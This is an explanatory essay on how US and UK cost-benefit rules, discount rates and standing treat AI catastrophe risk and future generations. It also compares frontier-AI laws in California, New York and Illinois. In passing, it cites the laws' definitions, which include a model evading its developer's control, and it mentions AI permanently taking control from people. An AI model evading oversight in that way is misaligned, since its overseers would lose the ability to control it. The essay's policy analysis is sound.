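# Future generations in AI policy: cost-benefit rules, discount rates and electoral terms

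## How governments weigh costs and benefits, and the argument from future generations

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) or fund research to make it safer have to decide how much weight to give people who do not exist yet. The question comes up with AI more than with most technologies because some researchers think advanced systems could kill most or all of humanity. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently and severely disempowered. They warn that answers to an earlier survey of the same kind shifted implausibly with small changes in wording, so the figure is rough.

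Extinction would kill everyone alive at the time and prevent any later generation from existing. Much of the philosophical writing on extinction focuses on the second harm. Officials mostly use cost-benefit analysis, as they do for road safety and air pollution, and this method gives the two harms very different weight.

### What a cost-benefit analysis is

In a cost-benefit analysis, analysts add up a policy's gains and losses in money and compare the totals. They value each effect at what people would pay for it, which is easier to work out for a faster train journey than for a death prevented. For deaths, they find out what people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying and scale that up to a value of a statistical life (VSL), which US agencies estimate mainly from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. When an effect can't be priced, agencies describe it in words and weigh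 it alongside the monetary totals, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024).

Both totals measure change against a baseline, which is the world the analyst expects without the policy. For AI, the baseline is hard to specify because it has to include the safety work that companies would do anyway. A pessimistic guess about that work makes almost any intervention look good. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) warns more generally that overestimating the risks of carrying on as before makes government action look unduly attractive, while underestimating them makes it look less attractive than it should.

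### Who has to do one, and what happens when a proposal fails

In the United States, federal agencies must weigh costs and benefits when they write rules. President Bill Clinton created the present system in September 1993 with Executive Order 12866. An agency may propose or adopt a rule only after "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The word "justify" allows an agency to argue that a rule is worth its costs because of benefits the agency could not price, which matters a good deal for a harm as hard to price as human extinction.

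The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, checks the agencies' work. Rules that may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year need the fullest analysis. President Biden doubled that threshold in 2023, but Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, gives it as $100 million again. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, wrote the memo because President Trump had just extended the review to agencies that earlier presidents had left outside it, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Agencies follow Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions on how to analyse a proposed regulation. The version in force dates from 2003, because the Biden administration replaced it in November 2023 and the Trump administration rescinded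 the replacement in January 2025, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The 2003 circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion, as the effects of a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe very probably would.

The agency sends OIRA its draft rule with the assessment of costs and benefits, and OIRA passes both to other agencies and White House offices for comment. OIRA has 90 days to finish its review, which the budget director can extend once by up to 30. The agency may not publish the rule until OIRA finishes or the time runs out. Most of the argument happens in private during those weeks. The review ends when OIRA clears the draft, with or without changes, when OIRA sends it back with a letter, or when the agency withdraws it. According to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*, OIRA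 completed 450 reviews in 2025.

A returned draft is the closest thing to a rejection. Clark lists the grounds for returning one: poor analysis, a standard that the analysis does not justify, a conflict with other orders or statutes, or inconsistency with the President's policies and priorities. A rule with large estimated net benefits can therefore be returned because it conflicts with the President's priorities. Conversely, an agency must issue a rule that Congress has ordered even if the estimated costs exceed the benefits. An agency head who disagrees with OIRA can take the dispute to the President, but the order gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service treats the analysis as one of several inputs and says that agencies do not usually base their decisions on it alone.

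Since January 2025, new rules have faced a second hurdle. Under Executive Order 14192, an agency must identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one, and the savings must more than cover the new rule's costs. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the order in effect has agencies compare a rule's costs with cost savings instead of with its benefits. If that is right, the lives that an AI rule might save would not count at this hurdle, however many there were.

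Much of what a government could do about AI never reaches OIRA. The 1993 order covers rules by agencies, not bills in Congress, and it exempts most rules on military or foreign affairs. It also doesn't cover grants for safety research, the kind of spending that Shulman and Thornley mainly propose for AI, because a grant is not a rule.

British officials would have to appraise such a grant if it were large. UK departments must follow the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on appraisal, when they develop proposals involving significant public spending, and they should also use it for the impact assessments that accompany new regulation. Appraisal has four stages: officials set out why the government should act and what it wants to achieve, cut a long list of options to a short list, analyse the short list in detail, and pick the option that offers the best value for money. For each option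 on the short list, they subtract costs from benefits to get a "net present social value". They also work out the benefit-cost ratio, which is below one when the priced costs exceed the priced benefits.

A proposal does not have to reach a set benefit-cost ratio. Officials rule out options that miss the proposal's objectives early on, whatever their ratio. But a ratio below one "does not automatically constitute poor value for money", according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), because officials must also consider unpriced effects, risk, the cost to the public purse and who gains and loses. Officials then advise ministers, who make the decision. Ministers can therefore adopt an AI policy with a low ratio or reject one with a high ratio.

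### Present value

Costs and benefits rarely arrive together. A safety programme costs money from its first year, while the disaster it might prevent could be a decade or more away. To compare the two, analysts convert every future amount into its present value, which is what the amount is worth today. The formula is

present value = future amount ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the amount arrives. Take a benefit of 100 dollars due in ten years, with a rate of 3%. Multiplying 1.03 by itself ten times gives about 1.34, and 100 divided by 1.34 is about 74. So the benefit is worth 74 dollars today, and a government that could get it for 60 dollars now should do so, while one that had to pay 80 should not. Read the other way, 74 dollars that grew by 3% a year would reach 100 at the end of the decade.

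Discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation, which analysts do first. Economists give two main reasons for discounting. People generally prefer to have good things sooner, and money spent on one project could have earned a return in another. The UK has long set its discount rate with the Ramsey rule, a formula that combines impatience with expected economic growth.

The choice of rate matters more over longer periods. US agencies have to report their results at both 3% and 7%, and at 7% the same 100 dollars is worth only about 51 today. The University of York (2026) reports that the UK government has just lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, after a review that a York professor co-wrote. Analysts discount prevented deaths with the same formula as everything else, because they have already converted them into money.

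### Three groups of people

The term "future generations" covers two quite different groups of people, and the argument about AI depends on distinguishing them. People alive today are a third group.

People alive today are the easiest to include in a cost-benefit analysis. They can say what they would pay to be safer, and economists can also measure their choices about jobs and bike helmets.

Other people will be born whatever we do, such as children born next year and, on most forecasts, the people who will live with the effects of today's carbon emissions in 2080. Policy may change which individuals are born, but there will be people either way. They cannot pay for anything yet, so analysts assume that they will value their safety much as we value ours, then discount that value.

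The remaining group consists of people who will exist only if humanity survives. No one in this group would suffer in an extinction, because they would never be born. Extinction would deprive them of existence, if people who never exist can be deprived of anything.

Which of the last two groups a person belongs to depends on the date of the disaster. Someone who would be born in 2040 will exist whether or not a disaster happens in 2050, but will exist only if humanity survives a disaster in 2035. Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a global catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. Most of the rest would go to children born between 2025 and 2035. Like an ordinary appraisal, the calculation leaves out the descendants all these people might go on to have.

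For longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, that omission is enormous. Their best-known argument is that the number of people who could live in the future is vast, that their lives would probably be good, and that, other things being equal, a future with more good lives in it is better. They conclude that the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be the loss of everyone who might have come after, and that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermist aims but think that a democratic government cannot build policy on this argument. In their view, many voters reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed, and a government that accepted the argument would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for minuscule reductions in risk,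 and would soon lose their support.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley offer a rival to the argument from future generations that relies only on the interests of people alive today. A global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people, would be terrible for the present generation whether or not anyone came afterwards. Working mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. Governments already spend heavily on road safety. If the 1% is anywhere near right, and if there are affordable ways to reduce it, ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours spending much more on preventing catastrophes too. Both conditions are open to dispute, since there are no past global catastrophes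 from which to calculate a frequency.

The two arguments support many of the same policies but imply different rankings of disasters. The world's population is expected to stay under nine billion until 2035. If only deaths count, human extinction before then would be less than twice as bad as a disaster that killed five billion people and left the rest to rebuild. On the longtermist view, it would be worse by an almost unlimited factor. A government that counted only deaths among the living would therefore have strong reason to pay for research that makes a disaster less likely, but little special reason to pay for, say, a sealed refuge where a few thousand survivors could restart civilisation.

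### The steps of an appraisal

An official who prepares an appraisal of an AI-risk policy, or an outsider who checks one, can take the questions in this order:

1. Find out why the government wants to act. The reasons that ministers and agencies have already given for AI policy are a guide to which benefits they will accept as relevant.
2. Settle whose gains and losses count, and how many years ahead to look. The Green Book defines social value as value to UK residents, and most of the people whom a global catastrophe would kill live somewhere else.
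3. Put a money value on the deaths prevented.
4. Choose a discount rate.
5. Check whether the rate makes much difference. At 3%, ten years of discounting removes about a quarter of a benefit, and estimates of the risk itself can differ by far more than that.
6. Estimate how much risk the policy would remove. Where nobody can, run the sum backwards and ask how much it would have to remove to cover its cost. Economists call this break-even analysis.
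7. Compare the result with published estimates that count only people alive today.
8. Subtract what the same people would lose if the policy slowed AI down, such as medicines that arrive later.
9. Add future people, and see whether the answer changes.
10. Ask whether politicians who face an election in a few years would pay for it, and whether any institution could hold them to it afterwards.

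## The reasons officials give for AI policy

An appraisal starts from the reasons for acting, and some of the fullest official statements of the reasons for AI policy come from three US states that have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable and expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill passed in 2024 (the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. A legislature can give almost any reason for a law, so if American officials wanted to argue from the interests of future people, they could easily do so in these laws.

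### Three state laws with the same threshold

California's law sets its strictest requirements for developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

California's SB 53 opens with sixteen findings that give the legislators' reasons for the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The first findings cover California's lead in AI research and the expected benefits in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Later ones cover public trust, competition and whistleblowers. The legislators name hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers, and they want to avoid burdening smaller companies. No finding mentions people who are not yet born. The word "future"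 appears once, in a warning that smaller companies' models may also become dangerous.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
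- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Shulman and Thornley's global catastrophe, with at least five billion deaths, is about a hundred million times larger than the 50-person threshold. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers both human extinction and an attack that injured 51 people, and does not distinguish between them. The law does leave room for the difference elsewhere, since developers may set several tiers of risk in their plans, and in the last finding the legislators call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". They did not address whether that scale includes people who would never be born.

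The threshold is probably a round number, not the result of a calculation. An earlier draft of SB 53 used 100 people and $1 billion, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original bill used the same figures, as TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported. Both states then lowered the number of people to 50 and kept the $1 billion. If the two figures had been meant as equivalents, that change would have doubled the implied value of a casualty from $10 million to $20 million, and it is hard to believe anyone intended this.

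New York also adapted California's reasons. The amended act, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, opens with ten findings, all adapted from California's. New York's legislators left out California's list of dangers, so loss of control appears in their definition of catastrophic risk but not among their reasons. They also specified that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to publish a plan or report an incident, and up to $3 million for later ones. These limits are the same for an unreported danger to fifty people as for one to everyone.

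Hochul's stated worry was the burden on companies. In her memorandum on signing the first version, she objected to "broad compliance obligations" that the bill did not specify well enough (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought New York into line with California.

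Illinois went further than either state by becoming the first to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as theirs. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before final passage, contains no findings, so the reasons given here come from politicians' statements. Governor Pritzker spoke of guardrails for "responsible innovation and growth", according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor, wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", as quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. She also spoke of AI curing disease.

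New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's law, so the three laws are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. California's law left out future people, and the other two legislatures did not add them.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the White House

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has different aims, which Article 1 lists as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The market comes first partly because the EU based the Act mainly on its power to harmonise rules across the single market. The harm threshold is also far lower than in the American laws. A single death, or a breach of the rules that protect fundamental rights, can be a "serious incident" that companies must report. The Act has a separate "systemic risk"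 category for the largest models, and regulators presume a model belongs in it once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure.

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission asked in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that AI benefit all human beings, "including future generations". The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles, summarise those guidelines. They keep the benefit to all human beings and add a reference to monitoring long-term impacts on society and democracy, but leave out future generations. The omission may only be a matter of drafting. In the guidelines, the phrase was mainly about the environment and did not concern extinction.

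UK ministers have shifted their stated reasons for AI policy towards security and growth. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Its priorities became chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also promised that the change would help unleash economic growth.

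GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan presents winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that sign it promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, and the quoted passages set no numerical limit on harm.

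The accord's signatories want "a positive future for the American people and the world" and "a safe future for everyone". "Everyone" could include people born in 2100, but it more naturally means people now alive. Zachary Basu of Axios summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The table sorts the reasons in these texts and in the statements that officials made when they issued them.

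| Measure | Harm that counts | Deaths and damage | Rights | Security | Competitiveness and growth | Future generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Yes | Whistleblowers only | Yes | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
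| EU AI Act | One death can be a serious incident | Yes | Yes, centrally | Yes | Yes | No, though a recital mentions long-term impacts |
| UK AI Security Institute announcement | No number | Yes | No | Yes, centrally | Yes | No |
| White House accord | No number | Implied | No | Yes | Yes | Only "a safe future for everyone" |

Every row includes competitiveness or growth among the reasons, even where the measure restricts companies. Rights are central only in the EU. The selection is small and leaves out China, India and most of the world, so it supports conclusions only about some prominent Western measures, not about governments in general.

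### Officials who have mentioned future people or extinction

The clearest exception is the Declaration on Future Generations, which world leaders adopted at the United Nations in September 2024. It is not legally binding, but it commits governments to take the interests of future generations into account. It defines them as generations that do not yet exist and "who will inherit this planet", which assumes that somebody will inherit it. The definition therefore fits people who will exist only if humanity survives much less well than people who will be born whatever we do. Leaders put their main commitments on AI in a separate text adopted the same day, the Global Digital Compact.

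Some leaders have talked about extinction directly. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, did so in her State of the Union speech in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did so in October, a few days before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. Both quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. He promised to keep his listeners safe and to give them and their children the opportunities AI could bring.

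These speeches show that officials can take extinction seriously without longtermism. Neither leader needed to mention people who would never be born. Mentioning children doesn't change this much, since most listeners' children already exist. Many of their grandchildren don't exist yet, but a politician who mentions grandchildren usually assumes that they will be born and asks what kind of world they will live in. Whether humanity should continue for the sake of people who would otherwise never exist is a separate question, and it doesn't come up in any of these documents or speeches.

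Officials rarely appeal to future people when giving reasons for the AI measures above, but they do in other policy areas, most often climate and the environment.

### Which AI measures officials appraised in money

One possible explanation is that appraisal rules leave future people out of a proposal before ministers see it. If so, measures that went through a quantified appraisal should differ from those that did not.

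The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which accompanied the first proposal for the AI Act, put the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. For a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the Commission assumed a price of about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission described the benefits to safety and fundamental rights but did not put a total value on them. It therefore couldn't subtract costs from benefits, and its choice among the options rested on a judgement that the benefits were worth the costs.

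The assessment also predates the part of the Act most relevant to catastrophe. The Commission's proposal was about particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Council, which represents member states' governments, and the European Parliament later added the rules on general-purpose models and negotiated the duties on models with systemic risk. The 2021 figures therefore cover neither the cost of those duties nor any disaster they might prevent.

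California requires state agencies to assess major regulations in dollars, and the California Privacy Protection Agency did so for a package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In 2024, the agency estimated that businesses would pay about $3.5 billion in the first year, but it later narrowed the rules and cut the estimate. The benefits it estimated in dollars came from less cybercrime, rising from about $1.5 billion in 2027 to about $66 billion in 2036. It could not put a figure on the discrimination or loss of privacy that the rules on automated decisions are meant to prevent, so the totals show little about how those decisions affect people who apply for a job or a loan.

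The nearest US federal example was a reporting rule for large models that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. Companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations would have had to send the department quarterly reports on their safety tests and security. The department justified the rule on national defence grounds. It estimated the hours of paperwork but put no dollar value on the information the government would gain. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the rule became final.

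In all three cases, officials could price the burden on companies much more easily than the benefit to the public. They had not put a value on a catastrophe for anyone, including people alive today, so a discount rate was not the reason they left out future people.

Most of the other measures did not undergo formal appraisal. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed statutes, which the federal order on cost-benefit analysis does not cover. California's legislators wrote that policy should "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". This is a form of cost-benefit reasoning, but it is not quantified. The White House accord gives analysts little to cost. It imposes no legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method.

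Outsiders can't always estimate a policy's costs and benefits themselves. An executive order that Trump issued on June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. In September a group of advocates asked him to publish it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to the models. Outsiders can't estimate what such a framework costs or how much risk it removes without knowing what companies have to do under it.

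### How far appraisal rules explain the silence

Officials don't mention future people more often where cost-benefit rules don't apply. The three state laws and the accord were not subject to federal appraisal, and the closest any of them comes to mentioning future people is "a safe future for everyone". This is some evidence against the idea that the rules are the main reason officials leave future people out, but it is weak because the measures are few and the state laws are near copies of one another.

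The rules could still matter indirectly. Officials who spend their careers on ordinary appraisals may come to think of benefits as going to identifiable people within a few decades, and may draft bills and speeches in the same way. Some of the appraisal manuals mention later generations, so this way of thinking may be narrower than the rules. These texts cannot show whether officials think this way.

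Other explanations fit the documents at least as well. Officials' legal powers shape the reasons they give. The EU relied on the single market, and the Commerce Department had to argue from defence because its proposal rested on a defence statute. Politicians also have electoral reasons to talk about harms that voters can picture. The drafters of these laws may also have seen no need to mention future generations. A requirement to report a model that has escaped its developer's control would protect both people alive today and their descendants, so a legislator who cares a great deal about the long-term future could vote for SB 53 without mentioning future generations.

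This last explanation works less well for expensive measures than for cheap ones like disclosure, for which the safety of people alive today is plainly reason enough. An official who proposed spending billions on AI safety, or holding back a profitable model for a year, would have to say how much the reduction in risk was worth, and that would depend a good deal on whose lives the official was allowed to count.

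## Whose interests count, and for how long

In economics, a person has "standing" in a cost-benefit analysis if the analyst counts that person's gains and losses. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an analysis of a rule that prevented a worldwide AI catastrophe would count roughly 24 times as many lives saved if everyone had standing as it would if only Americans did. The analyst makes this choice before estimating any risk or putting a dollar value on any life. The period of the analysis also limits whose interests count, since an analysis that stops after 30 years leaves out harm to anyone in the thirty-first.

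American presidents have mostly left open whose interests count, and for how long. In the 1981 order that began the present practice, President Reagan told agencies not to regulate unless the potential "benefits to society" outweighed the potential costs to society (McCabe 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules*). President Clinton's 1993 order calls for agencies to assess "all costs and benefits". Neither phrase makes clear whether agencies should count effects on a Canadian or on someone born in 2100. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) answered that question in Circular A-4.

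### The 2003 circular

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States". Agencies could also estimate effects abroad but had to report them separately. Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed OMB's later revision, quotes both instructions in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). Under these instructions, an agency's main estimate includes effects on an immigrant living in Texas but not on a Canadian living in Toronto.

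OMB later decided that its wording was unclear. For example, an American who lives in Toronto is a citizen, but anything that happens to her there is also an effect beyond the border. OMB (2023) also complained that agencies had long counted some effects on foreigners and ignored others, often without explaining why.

The 2003 circular deals with later generations mainly where it discusses discounting. OMB reminded agencies that future citizens cannot take part in decisions that affect them, and that today's society owes their interests some consideration. It suggested but did not require that an agency whose rule has important effects on later generations discuss those effects in words and add a calculation at a lower discount rate.

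The analysis period has no fixed limit. It should be long enough to cover all the important benefits and costs, and the agency decides which are important.

### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

The Biden administration's revision kept Americans as the usual focus but gave agencies more room to count everyone else. OMB's draft of April 2023 listed four situations in which effects on foreigners might belong in the main analysis:

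- they are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate directly;
- they are a useful stand-in for national interests, such as security or diplomacy;
- counting worldwide harm might encourage other countries to regulate the same problem;
- a legal obligation requires or supports a worldwide calculation.

A rule to prevent an AI catastrophe could have qualified on at least the second and third grounds. A pandemic engineered with a model's help would cross borders, and other governments might be more willing to restrict their developers if the United States restricted its own.

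The American Petroleum Institute and allied groups objected to the reasoning about other countries, arguing that tying a rule to foreign reciprocity would often be "extremely speculative". Business organisations pointed out that countries have an incentive to free ride on others' efforts to solve a shared problem. OMB replied that agencies should examine the evidence on reciprocity and free riding case by case. That was reasonable, but it would have been difficult for an agency writing an AI rule, because the case for counting worldwide effects would have rested partly on a forecast of what China would do.

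OMB also had to decide whether an analysis of worldwide effects needed a separate analysis of effects on the United States. Some commenters wanted one in every case, and a car industry group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that an agency could always approximate the American part from the country's share of world population or income. OMB thought such shares would sometimes be inaccurate and allowed exceptions. For human extinction, however, the population share would work well, since Americans' share of the deaths would equal their share of the world's population.

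The revision made smaller changes to the rules on time. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), agencies were to start counting in the year a rule begins to have effects, even if that year is far off, and continue until they had covered every benefit and cost that could affect the decision. Most of this was already implied in the 2003 text. The change would have helped a little with AI by making it harder to justify ending an analysis before the danger arrived.

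The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. On January 31, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which also set the ten-for-one rule. Section 6 required the budget director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one of September 17, 2003. OMB did so on February 12, so the revision had governed most final rules for about six weeks.

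OMB does not appear to have replaced the 2003 text since. The White House's list of OMB memoranda includes no new version of Circular A-4 up to late June 2026, and in February Cordes called the 2003 circular the guiding document. He thinks it still works but would have been better with some of the changes.

For a research grant, an analyst would instead use Circular A-94, OMB's guidance on federal programmes. In OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), the budget director withdrew the 2023 version of this circular too and restored most of the 1992 guidelines.

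Cordes suggests a middle way on counting benefits to foreigners. If a benefit is worth what Americans would pay for it, the analyst can ask what Americans would pay to help people abroad. He reads the research as showing that they would pay something for environmental benefits to foreigners, but less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit. He would report the foreign benefits separately as a range, with the full amount as the upper bound. On this approach, foreigners count only as far as Americans care about them, and an analyst could weight future people the same way.

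### The Green Book's limits

The British restriction to residents excludes more people, because UK residents are less than 1% of the world's population. Overseas aid is treated differently because its purpose is to help foreigners. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) says that the normal discount rates may not suit aid projects, since growth and the risk of catastrophe vary between countries, and that officials should consult the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office.

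The standard table of discount rates in the Treasury's February 2026 guidance ends at year 125. The guidance does not forbid officials to consider later effects, but the table gives them no rate to apply to those effects.

For any proposal with effects beyond 50 years, officials must discount the effects in the normal way, then repeat the calculation without pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that counts later wellbeing for less only because it is later. The Treasury adopted this test because the economist Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, concluded that pure time preference was not ethically defensible where a decision moved wealth significantly and irreversibly from the future to the present.

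If a cheap power station causes £10 billion of property damage in 100 years, that damage counts as about £508 million today at the standard rates in the February guidance. Without pure time preference, it counts as £774 million. The Treasury estimates that impatience alone accounts for the £266 million difference, which is part of the transfer from later people. Officials have to explain both results in the business case, but they don't have to choose the option that does better on the second. The table of rates without pure time preference continues past year 300, and the same damage in that year would count as £35 million.

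The academics who reviewed the discount rate for the government in 2026 also advised officials to report undiscounted effects separately, as a matter of fairness. A minister could then see the undiscounted £10 billion beside the discounted figures.

The test suits a disaster that leaves survivors worse off, such as an AI system permanently taking control away from people. It suits extinction much less well, because it measures what people alive now take from later people, and after an extinction there would be no later people.

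### A toxin in 2120

Suppose a chemical plant can either seal its waste properly now or leave it to leak in 2120, when it would poison 1,000 people who have not yet been born. An analyst in either country could still count the harm, though discounting might make it a small entry in the sum. The British table covers 2120, and an American agency could extend its analysis that far if it judged the harm important.

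If an AI catastrophe killed everyone in 2035, the analyst could count the deaths of the people alive that year but would have no entry for the billions of people who would otherwise have lived later. An analyst who applied the method mechanically would even record a small gain, because the leaking waste would no longer poison anyone in 2120.

The OMB and Treasury manuals treat future people as recipients of benefits and harms, such as clean air or a polluted river, and the analyst estimates what these are worth to them. OMB wrote about future citizens "affected by" today's choices, and the Treasury writes about wealth that passes between generations. Neither OMB's 2003 circular nor the Treasury's discounting guidance contains a method for valuing the loss of people who would never be born.

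The British guidance accounts for catastrophe in the discount rate, which includes an allowance for unpredictable risks such as natural disasters. The allowance makes every later benefit count for a little less, but it does not add any benefit for preventing a catastrophe. The Treasury limits the allowance to risks that appraisals do not normally include. An AI safety programme aims to reduce a catastrophic risk, so officials appraising one would have to estimate the reduction separately and enter it as a benefit.

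There is a good practical argument for leaving out people who would never exist. If an additional life counted as a benefit at close to the value of a death prevented, a government payment that led to more births would appear to have benefits far above its cost, and free contraception would appear to do enormous harm. Few officials would accept either result, and it is hard to see how a manual could count people who would have been alive in 2120 but are never born without also counting the children whom couples today decide not to have.

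The opposing argument starts from the toxin case. It seems odd for a government to pay to keep 1,000 people healthy in 2120 but pay nothing to help ensure that anyone is alive then. Someone who finds this odd doesn't have to accept that every additional birth is a benefit. They could hold that human extinction is a loss separate from the number of lives, just as the extinction of a species is worse than the deaths of its last members. The manuals don't assign a monetary value to that loss either.

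Agencies could still include it among the effects they describe in words because they cannot price them. But OIRA may not give the description any weight. It would be weighed against a compliance cost in dollars, and an agency that relied on it would be asking OIRA to accept a contested moral claim that the agency's own manual does not mention.

### Mistakes about scope

The easiest mistake is to compare worldwide benefits with domestic costs. Suppose an AI rule costs American companies $3 billion and prevents $25 billion of harm worldwide, spread evenly by population. The benefits are more than eight times the costs, but only about $1 billion of them go to Americans, so the rule fails if only Americans count. It may well pass on a worldwide basis, provided the analyst adds the costs abroad, such as higher prices for foreign customers or delays to products they would have used. Either basis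 can be defended. Readers can catch the mistake by checking which population each total covers, especially when the benefits are labeled "worldwide" and the costs are not.

Foreign shareholders bear part of the cost when an American company complies with a rule, so an analysis strictly limited to Americans would leave out their share. An analysis that counts all of the company's costs but only the benefits to Americans makes the rule look worse than it is.

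Costs and benefits can also be counted over different periods. A licensing scheme costs money every year, so an analyst who adds up ten years of costs and fifty years of benefits has counted forty years of protection without the cost of providing it. The opposite mistake is to count the cost of building a safety system but stop before the years in which it would prevent any harm. Readers can spot both mistakes by comparing the start and end dates for costs and benefits. If the analysis omits those dates, they are the first thing to ask for.

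Payments between people normally cancel out in a cost-benefit analysis, since a fine costs a company exactly what the state gains. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* describes how much this can shrink a total. In 2024, the US Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy that it expected to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of them, its analysis counted only $163 million in lower compliance costs, because the tax itself was a payment from some Americans to others. In AI policy, the payer may be foreign. If only Americans have standing, a fine on a Chinese developer is a pure gain to the United States, and an analyst who cancels it out is in effect giving the developer standing.

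An analyst can also leave a rule's costs or benefits without a dollar value. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), although it still measures the cut in emissions. Costs in dollars and benefits in tonnes can't be combined into a net total, so a reader who sees a net total has reason to check what it leaves out.

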